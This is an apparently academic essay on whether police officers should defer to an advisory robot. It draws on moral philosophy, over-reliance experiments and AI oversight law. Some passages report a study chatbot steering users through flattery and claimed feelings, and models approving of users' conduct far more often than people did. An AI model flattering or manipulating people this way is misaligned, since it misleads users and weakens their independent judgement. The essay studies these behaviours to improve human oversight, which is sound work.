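Arithmetic supports deferring to a more accurate robot. Suppose an officer decides correctly in 80 cases out of 100 and a robot in 90, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases, and the robot is right in 18 of them. If the officer always follows the robot, he gets 90 right. If he gives its advice "some weight" and follows it in a random half of their disagreements, he gets 85 right. This compromise wrongs five more people than obedience does, even though it feels more responsible.

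The robot at the station only makes recommendations, but if Raz is right, an officer who knew he had such a robot would have good reason to treat them as binding.

### What the officer must know first

According to Placani in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, which means forming reliable beliefs about it. An officer can't meet this condition just by hearing that the robot does better on average.

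An officer needs to know in which cases the robot does better. Suppose the police stop 1,000 men. The robot can check 900 against a record, and the other 100 have no papers. The officer would misjudge 90 of the first group and 15 of the second, while the robot would misjudge 27 and 30. The department could truthfully announce that the robot makes 57 mistakes to the officer's 105, even though it makes twice as many as he does about men without papers. He would do best to follow the robot when it has a record and trust himself when it doesn't, which would leave only 42 mistakes. Raz's test allows this, since someone can be an authority for one person on one subject and for nobody on another.

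The officer also needs to know who decided which detentions were mistakes. A record of which men later appeared in court, for example, doesn't show whether holding anybody was proportionate. Even a fair standard for mistakes doesn't settle how many harmless people the police may detain to prevent one assault, which is partly a political question. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, a robot that weighed these harms more wisely than the legislature would still have no right to impose its decision.

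*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) discusses a further problem with checking a moral expert's record. People can tell whether the expert has been right only if they can already recognise right answers, in which case they hardly need the expert. Howell replies that they can test an expert on questions they judge well and trust it on others, or accept someone else's word for its record, as they do with scientists. A police force could test a robot on settled cases in this way, but it would then have to assume that the robot does as well on disputed cases, where the officer most wants help.

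Finally, the officer may know something that the robot doesn't. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should normally defer to an AI system with a proven advantage, but should hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
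- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the example with 26 disagreements, suppose the officer overrules the robot in only six, because he noticed something it missed, and is right in five of those. He now gets 94 cases right, more than if he obeyed every time. Lange presents this approach as an alternative to Raz's idea of replacing one's own reasons. In practice the two are close, since a user who finds none of the four exceptions defers.

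Exceptions are hard to recognise. Lange warns that people may assume a successful system has already considered whatever they have noticed. For example, the officer might see that the man is shivering and assume the robot's cameras detected it too. Lange concludes that few current systems deserve this kind of deference, although some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. A robot that recommends detention would be much harder to test because mistaken detentions are so rarely discovered.

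### Acting rightly without understanding why

Few philosophers would object to an officer relying on a reliable robot to tell him that a warrant exists, but they disagree about whether he should rely on it to tell him that detaining someone is right. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He is happy to depend on the map app, but thinks depending on Google Morals would show that the user lacks something, even if its answers were true.

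Howell worries less when people ask a machine for help applying values they already hold than when they adopt new ones from it. At the station, the officer may believe that a vague suspicion doesn't justify a night in a cell and let the robot help him apply this belief. But he may also come to think, only because the robot keeps recommending it, that men without papers belong in cells. He has then adopted a value from a machine without any reason of his own for holding it.

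Hills (2013) says in *Moral Testimony* that people who defer lack moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words, follow another person's explanation and work out the answer in a similar case. An officer who releases a man because the robot said so may not know what to do the next night, when a man has papers but is travelling with a frightened child.

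Hills also thinks such an officer's action lacks moral worth, because he did the right thing without acting on the reasons that made it right. Sarah McGrath discussed the same problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both philosophers hold that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

Hills does not conclude that deferring is always unacceptable. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it, and who should accept women's word that a man is sexist even when he can't see why. Similarly, an officer who knows that he becomes harsh at the end of a double shift has good reason to accept a recommendation of leniency that he doesn't fully understand.

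Other philosophers question whether understanding matters as much as Hills thinks, or whether she has described it correctly. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* suggests that understanding more can make it harder to act well. In its example, a couple, Joe and Sue, are deciding whether to invite someone. Joe sees only the two main reasons, while Sue also weighs every minor one, and Joe may find it easier to do the right thing.

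Enoch's *Moral Deference* defends deferring more directly. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so someone who can consult a better judge is sometimes morally required to defer. He thinks this can be admirable. He attributes the remaining unease to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements, which someone who defers may lack. We want the officer to care that this particular man is frightened, but an officer who only wants to do whatever is right may not care about that.

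For a single night, Enoch has the better argument, because an officer shouldn't risk another person's liberty to improve his own character. Deferring may make the officer's own action less admirable, but if he refuses to defer and gets it wrong, the man spends the night in a cell.

This is less clear over a whole career. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks it is worse to keep a moral belief on someone else's word than to form it that way. Someone may rely on a friend's word about the mating habits of arctic foxes for 20 years, but if he still believes it is wrong to hunt them to extinction only because the friend said so, he should have thought about it by then. Knutzen also limits initial deference to urgent cases, because in other cases people can suspend judgement and think.

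An officer who works with the robot every night can't treat each case as an exception. He could follow its advice tonight and discuss the case with a colleague tomorrow. If he never discusses the cases, he won't be able to tell when the robot has made a mistake, and the people it misjudges will suffer too.

### Whether it matters that the expert is a machine

Enoch's argument would apply to any sufficiently reliable source, human or not. A calculator doesn't need to understand arithmetic to be such a source, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that many people already treat one as an authority and don't do the sum themselves.

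Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks ethics is different because knowing whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, rights and justice. He doubts that a machine could do this without becoming a full moral agent. If he is right, a robot that isn't a full moral agent can't understand why a detention is cruel. It might still predict which detentions a careful panel of reviewers would condemn, and an accurate prediction could be enough for Enoch's purposes.

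Sparrow's doubts are a stronger objection to the idea that the robot could handle easy cases and pass difficult ones to a person. He argues that recognising an ethically difficult case takes the same kind of judgement as resolving it. If the robot can't be trusted to resolve difficult cases, it can't be trusted to recognise them either, so the officer would have to do that himself.

Howell's example of a man with amnesia suggests that the machine is not the main source of the unease. If the man learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. If he learns that he used to believe abortion is wrong, it seems odd to adopt that belief just because he once held it, even though he would be deferring to himself. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, which is that people regard one another as roughly equal judges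 in moral matters. In that case, the unease should fade if a machine proved to be a better judge than its user.

The practical differences between a machine and a human expert seem more important. An officer can ask his sergeant why she would hold the man, and hear her hesitate. Lange notes that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt as people do. A system could print its reasons, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that such displays can make people credit it with understanding and superior knowledge and defer to it more. A harsh sergeant also affects only one station, while faulty software can make the same mistake in every station. A police force therefore needs better evidence about a machine than about any one sergeant.

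### Mercy

An officer shows mercy when he lawfully could detain a man, and is able to, but releases him out of concern for him. A robot that recommends release whenever a risk score is below 30 is lenient but not merciful in this sense, because it couldn't have recommended anything else. Adding a random element to its software would change that, but the robot still wouldn't be merciful, because mercy also requires seeing something in the man's situation as a reason to relent. If the officer obeys the robot automatically, the man is released but nobody has shown him mercy.

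He may not care. He wants to go home, and a lenient rule has the advantage of covering people whom officers rarely pity.

However, a rule covers only the cases somebody foresaw. Engineers are unlikely to have included an exception for a man whose daughter is getting married in the morning. Mercy is therefore a good reason to let the officer release someone the robot would detain, but it gives him no reason to detain someone the robot would release.

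### An answerable human

The man at the station can also ask why the officer is holding him, and an officer who has deferred can say only that the robot recommended it. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, by Star and Delmas, discusses a rival to Raz's theory developed by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. In Darwall's "second-personal" account, authority depends on relationships in which people can make demands on one another and hold one another accountable. Being right more often isn't enough, which is why a stranger who knows more about pensions than I do can't order me to save.

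One reply is that officers already rely on instruments that can't be held responsible. A driver who fails a breath test can challenge the officer who used it and the officials who approved it, and the police could answer for a robot in the same way. Someone facing detention would also presumably rather be free without an explanation than locked up with one, so a robot that prevented many wrongful detentions might serve him better than an officer who could explain each one.

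People often discover a wrongful detention only because someone had to explain it. If an officer has to tell a man why he is being held, the man can point out that the name on the warrant isn't his. Answerability therefore protects people from harm, but only if the person who answers can change the decision. If the officer has to defend a recommendation that he could not reject, the man has someone to blame, but pointing out the mistake won't get him released.

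### Respect between persons

Sparrow mainly criticizes the case for armed robots, including Arkin's claim that they could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He argues that this claim justifies using them only if what matters is the number of civilians killed, a consequentialist premise that many people reject. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Civilians are entitled to expect that nobody will kill them deliberately or negligently, so Sparrow thinks soldiers could reasonably be held to a standard of perfection.

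This argument is less convincing for detention. The law usually lets police hold people on reasonable suspicion, so some innocent people will spend time in custody even if every officer behaves properly. Comparing the error rates of officers and robots is then a natural way to choose between them.

Sparrow also considers the reply that civilians might prefer robots. He says that people who must choose between robots and badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds are choosing under threat, and their choice doesn't justify the attack. That seems right, but if the soldiers or police are coming anyway, the preference is still a good reason to send whichever is less dangerous, as a consequentialist would say.

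His deeper objection is about respect. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody seems to have decided whether this particular person should die.

Sparrow then finds a weakness in his own argument. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victim and the commander who launched it. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom he will kill either, and people have not generally concluded that such missiles are forbidden. Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and takes it to mean that people think such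 killing treats human beings like vermin. He admits that this foundation is weaker than critics of the weapons might want, but thinks it can support a ban.

Detention by a robot has no comparable convention yet, and people who expect contempt from officers may feel more respected by a machine. Whether the man is treated as a person at the station also depends largely on the officer, who treats him as one by listening to him, considering the robot's advice and making up his own mind. If the officer only reads out the recommendation, it is hard to say that anybody is treating the man as a person.

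Respect can also conflict with safety. If a robot would have prevented a frightened officer from shooting a man by mistake, respect for the man seems a poor reason not to have used it, since he gains nothing from being shot by a human. Respect is a stronger reason against deferring to the robot when it recommends violence, because a person could then die without anyone having judged that he should.

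### Letting the machine stop force but not license it

Mercy, answerability and respect all count more heavily against force than against restraint. Nobody is owed an explanation for being let go, and leaving a man alone rarely insults him. This suggests an asymmetric rule, under which the robot's advice can stop the officer from using force but can't justify his using it. He must have grounds of his own that he can explain. He may still use the robot's advice as a lead, for instance by looking up a warrant that it mentions.

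The rule would let the officer at the station release the man without papers. It would also stop a vindictive colleague from locking up a man for talking back, if the robot recommended release.

*Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* develops an idea that supports the rule. When people disagree about whether an act is permissible but agree that it is permissible not to do it, caution favours refraining. For example, many people think eating meat is wrong, but few think vegetarianism is.

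An invented example illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of the asymmetric rule. The police stop 1,100 men, of whom 100 would attack someone if released. The officer would detain 80 of the dangerous men and 100 of the harmless ones. The robot does better and would detain 90 of the dangerous men and 50 of the harmless ones. The officer's and the robot's errors are independent.

| Who decides | Harmless men detained | Dangerous men released |
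|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 100 | 20 |
| Robot alone | 50 | 10 |
| Asymmetric rule | 5 | 28 |

Compared with the officer alone, the rule spares 95 harmless men and releases eight more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if an attack is less than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary detention. Compared with following the robot every time, the rule spares 45 harmless men and releases 18 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if an attack is less than 2.5 times as bad. If the officer and the robot tend to make the same mistakes, the rule will spare fewer harmless men and release fewer dangerous ones.

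These trade-offs may be good ones for shoplifting, but they are terrible in the case of a man who has threatened to kill his former wife. Not everyone agrees that releasing him is permissible, so the argument from caution no longer applies. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) makes the more general point that one can't straightforwardly draw practical conclusions from moral uncertainty, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare what is at stake according to different moral theories.

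A defender of the rule could say that the police are responsible for locking up the harmless man, whereas the attacker is responsible for his own attack. But the police have also undertaken to protect the woman. Spain's VioGén system had given low risk scores to many of the women who were later killed, which shows that a machine can recommend too little action as well as too much.

The rule could protect her if it also covered decisions to withdraw protection. A low score alone would then never be enough to end her protection. A high score could justify measures that don't coerce anyone, such as a patrol past her house or a place in a refuge. If protecting her required detaining the man and the robot advised against it, a senior officer could decide.

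The officer could also mistake the robot's silence for approval if it is allowed to object to force and doesn't. This might make him more confident, as random agreement did in the drone experiments.

There also has to be an exception for immediate danger, because an officer can't consult a senior colleague while a man is running at someone with a knife. This exception is hard to limit, because a frightened officer who mistakes a phone for a knife will sincerely believe it applies to him, and he is one of the people the robot's restraint was supposed to stop.

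## Ways to keep reliance in line with performance

Under the asymmetric rule, the officer at the railway station needs grounds of his own before he detains anyone. If he is used to agreeing with the robot, he may not notice that his grounds are really the robot's. A police force can try to prevent this by changing his procedures or the way the robot presents its advice, and legislators can set requirements for both.

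A good remedy reduces harmful switches without reducing helpful ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, rejecting correct advice is also an error, called under-reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers check only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Officer A in the first section's example would pass that test, even though he followed good and bad advice equally often.

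### Making people think before they follow

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions because they push people to analyse a case as they decide it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the cases. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, click a button to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

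| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing procedures reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (d = 0.36) and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong (d = 0.66). Participants still did much better on those cases without any AI. The procedures did not differ significantly from one another.

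Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject good advice. The AI was right in three-quarters of the cases, and the averages imply that participants got about 72% of those cases right when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% under forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes this as a drawback of forcing.

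By these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the machine is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the machine is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The estimate is rough, and people might react differently to a better machine. But a police force that imposed a pause before every decision could end up making more mistakes.

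It could instead require the pause only when the robot recommends detention. Officers would then reject some good recommendations to detain, a drawback the asymmetric rule already allows for, but they could immediately follow a recommendation to release.

Participants also found the forcing procedures more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked these procedures slightly less, but not significantly. Participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A force that chose a system by asking officers which they preferred might therefore buy the one whose advice they would check least.

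Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped those who don't. Tiredness could similarly weaken the effect on an officer at the end of a double shift, though being tired is different from disliking effort.

Deciding first does not guarantee independence. Participants in the drone experiments always recorded a judgement before the robot spoke, yet they still gave way in most disagreements. In the laboratory experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found that those who switched were no more confident in their new answer (48 out of 100) than in their old one (49), which suggests they gave way without being convinced. A police force could look for this by asking officers how confident they are before and after the robot's advice. A sergeant could then review cases in which an officer switched to detention but remained unsure.

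### Timely warnings and easier checks

A short warning may work better than a demand for more thought. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or claiming to have feelings. People without any protection followed its steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people warned by a separate program during the conversation. A warning that also required a written answer had no detectable benefit, but each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

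The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people who have to explain a choice may talk themselves into it. Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

At the station, a separate program might remind the officer that the robot has found no warrant and is judging only the man's behaviour. But that program would also influence the officer, so somebody would have to check its accuracy too. The warning program in *AI Watchdog* matched the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

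A force could also make the robot's advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit, and cognitive forcing as a way to change the effort. If the robot showed the photograph from the warrant beside a picture of the man, the officer could compare the faces in seconds. Making the officer work out the robot's reasons seems less promising. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but less than full ones did.

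This wouldn't help with a prediction that the man will abscond, which gives the officer nothing to compare.

### Practice with planted errors

Officers could also learn about a machine's mistakes before those mistakes hurt anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. To establish the AI's credibility, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

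Expertise therefore gave only partial protection against over-reliance. The opening run of correct suggestions may have contributed to it, but no comparison group saw errors from the start. A manufacturer's flawless demonstration could have the same effect on a police force.

Instructors can counter over-reliance by planting false recommendations among the practice cases. Airport security services similarly project images of imaginary weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly, but the researchers warned that this might not be enough to prevent errors. In earlier research described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when a machine was less reliable, but still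 fewer than when they did the work by hand.

Planting too many errors in practice cases could teach officers to ignore a good machine. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expect it to be flawless and overreact when it isn't. An officer who saw the machine fail in half his practice cases might dismiss it even if it were right 95% of the time at work.

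The practice cases should therefore contain errors in the same kinds of cases where the robot makes them, and about as often. In the previous section's example, the robot misjudged 3% of the men it could check against a record and 30% of those without papers. An officer who trained on cases with those error rates might learn to rely on it for the first group and be wary with the second. Instructors should use old cases, because a false recommendation planted in live work could put someone in a cell.

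### Equal paperwork

Some tools require officials to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Requiring one when they follow it as well would probably help only a little, judging by the invented figures in the section on discretion. In that example, releasing the man added an expected 2.5 hours of work, with half an hour spent on explanation and the rest coming from the risk of questions later, while detaining him added none.

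| Department's policy | Expected work if he releases | Expected work if he detains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overriding only | 2.5 hours | 0 | 2.5 hours |
| Reasons for both | 2.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Reasons for both, and no extra questions for having overruled the robot | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

In the last row, a release that goes wrong leads to ten hours of questions, as it would without a robot. Most of the pressure on the officer comes from those questions, so the department would have to change both its forms and how it assigns blame.

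A written reason may also be of little use if officers learn to paste in the same sentence each time. Recording what they checked, such as whether they opened the warrant, would probably be more useful. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. Officers could tick a box saying they had checked the warrant without looking at it, but a computer log would at least show whether they had opened it.

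### Plainer robots and plainer advice

Designers could also make the robot less humanlike. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues argue in *Overtrusting robots* that responsible designers should allow for people's tendency to anthropomorphise and counteract it where it does harm. A less humanlike design probably wouldn't reduce deference much, because names, faces and bodies had little effect in most of the experiments described earlier.

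Making people trust a robot less may not change what they do. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made it seem less reliable and trustworthy. Participants were still just as willing to follow its instructions, including unusual ones.

Removing a robot's claims to have feelings is easier to justify, because they can mislead people and the robot can be polite without them. Participants in *AI Watchdog* were relatively good at noticing when the chatbot presented itself as human, but they usually let it steer them anyway. Leaving such claims out would therefore be safer than training officers to spot them.

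The robot could also speak gently to the man but send the officer a short, plain message. This would still be courteous to the man, and the officer would be less likely to treat the recommendation as a kind colleague's view.

The content of that message may matter more than its tone. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians and lay people to choose between medical and police help for someone in a mental-health crisis, a decision close to police work. *Just Following AI Orders*, another version of the same study, reports that their choices were unbiased when they had no advice. Both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased algorithm told them what to do, but their decisions remained unbiased when its output was only a descriptive flag.

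A robot could likewise tell the officer that the man has changed his account twice and that it has found no warrant, without recommending that he be detained. The officer would have to decide what those facts justify. But a flag weak enough to protect people from a biased machine may also have little effect when the machine is right.

The robot should also say how sure it is in each case. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and found that over-reliance is reduced by first-person expressions of uncertainty, critiques by AI systems of their own answers, and explanations that help users verify an answer. Yet the robot in the drone study told participants that it could make mistakes, and most still deferred to it.

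The robot's general admission that it could be wrong applied equally to everything it said, so it didn't show which answers to doubt. Suppose a robot is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If it says it is unsure in 20 cases, and 8 of its mistakes are among them, the officer knows that 40% of the doubtful recommendations are wrong, but only 2.5% of the others. With only a general warning, the officer would face a 10% risk of error in every case.

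Having the robot say when it is unsure helps only if it is unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and if officers take notice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some of the participants who saw the AI's suggestion straight away were also shown its confidence, as a percentage, whenever it was uncertain. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only its suggestion and reasons. An officer might pay more attention to a plain sentence such as "I can't tell whether he is lying."

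### What developers ask of their models

If the robot runs on a commercial language model, how readily it contradicts the officer depends partly on the model's developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for computer code without wanting to learn to write it. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery, express its real confidence and encourage people to think for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells its models not to be sycophantic and to express uncertainty. Since October 2025 it has also told them to support users' relationships with other people and not to encourage emotional reliance on the model.

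Anthropic's test of reliance is whether the user would endorse it on reflection, which suits a programmer better than a police officer. An officer might, on reflection, be happy to let the robot decide, because it saves him effort and gives him an excuse. The test doesn't protect the man in the cell, who would not be happy with this but isn't the user. Anthropic's constitution does cover him in another way, since it also tells Claude to consider harm to other people.

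These documents state what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' conduct far more often than people did, which is a reason for doubt, although they were not testing compliance with either document. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A robot manufacturer can add its own instructions or use another company's model. So a police force would have to test the finished robot, for instance by having officers state mistaken views and counting how often it corrects them.

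### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls automation bias), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's high-risk list includes many systems for law enforcement and border control, including tools that, like VioGén, assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

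Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so authorities whose mistakes can lead to detention could act without a second check.

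People can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who learned about the chatbot's tricks beforehand flagged more of them, but followed its steering about as often as those who had received no briefing. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* similarly argues that formal oversight under the Act does not guarantee independent judgement. A psychiatrist may remain legally responsible for a decision while in practice deferring to a risk score.

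China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with a different problem. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It required providers to tell users they were dealing with AI and banned designs meant to make users dependent. A traffic robot in Hangzhou that asks a rider to reverse has no emotional relationship with him, so rules of this kind probably don't cover it. It is less clear whether they would cover a robot that regularly comforted distressed people at a police station.

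Reminding officers that a machine isn't human would do little, because they already know it. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher quoted in Newswav's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI*, warns that such reminders could make isolated chatbot users feel more alone.

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version calls for realistic testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand, but it doesn't define "appropriate levels" or require a person to approve every target. It covers only the military's weapons, so it would not apply to police forces or to an unarmed robot that advised soldiers to detain someone at a checkpoint.

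### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they let governments defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and that human then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

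The experiments with radiologists and drone operators support his claim about people's abilities. Officers' assurances would not refute it. In Tossell and colleagues' study, almost half of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer after its first recommendation, but none of them mentioned following it blindly. Some may have been persuaded, but an officer who defers can also sincerely believe he made up his own mind.

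People sometimes catch errors, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did, probably because they had other information about the family. Oversight may therefore be realistic only where officers have information the robot doesn't give them. Design also makes a difference, as the experiments with warnings and descriptive flags show. Article 14 places duties on designers as well as on the people who use their systems.

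Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. An officer who misses half the robot's mistakes can still hear the man's objection and let him go. Green's demand for evidence also has a drawback, since officers who seldom question a tool may still do better with it than without it. Spanish police might protect fewer women if they had to stop using VioGén until someone proved that officers can correct it.

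These replies show that human oversight can be worth having, but not that it makes a bad machine safe. A police force can measure how much protection oversight gives before deploying the robot. Suppose the force gives officers 200 old cases with known outcomes, and the robot's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them. If the officers correct 9 of the 20, the force should expect officers to miss more than half of the robot's mistakes. If they also reject 18 of the 180 correct recommendations, they have added twice as many errors as they removed. The force would then need to change the training or the procedure, or limit the robot to tasks where officers can check its recommendations.
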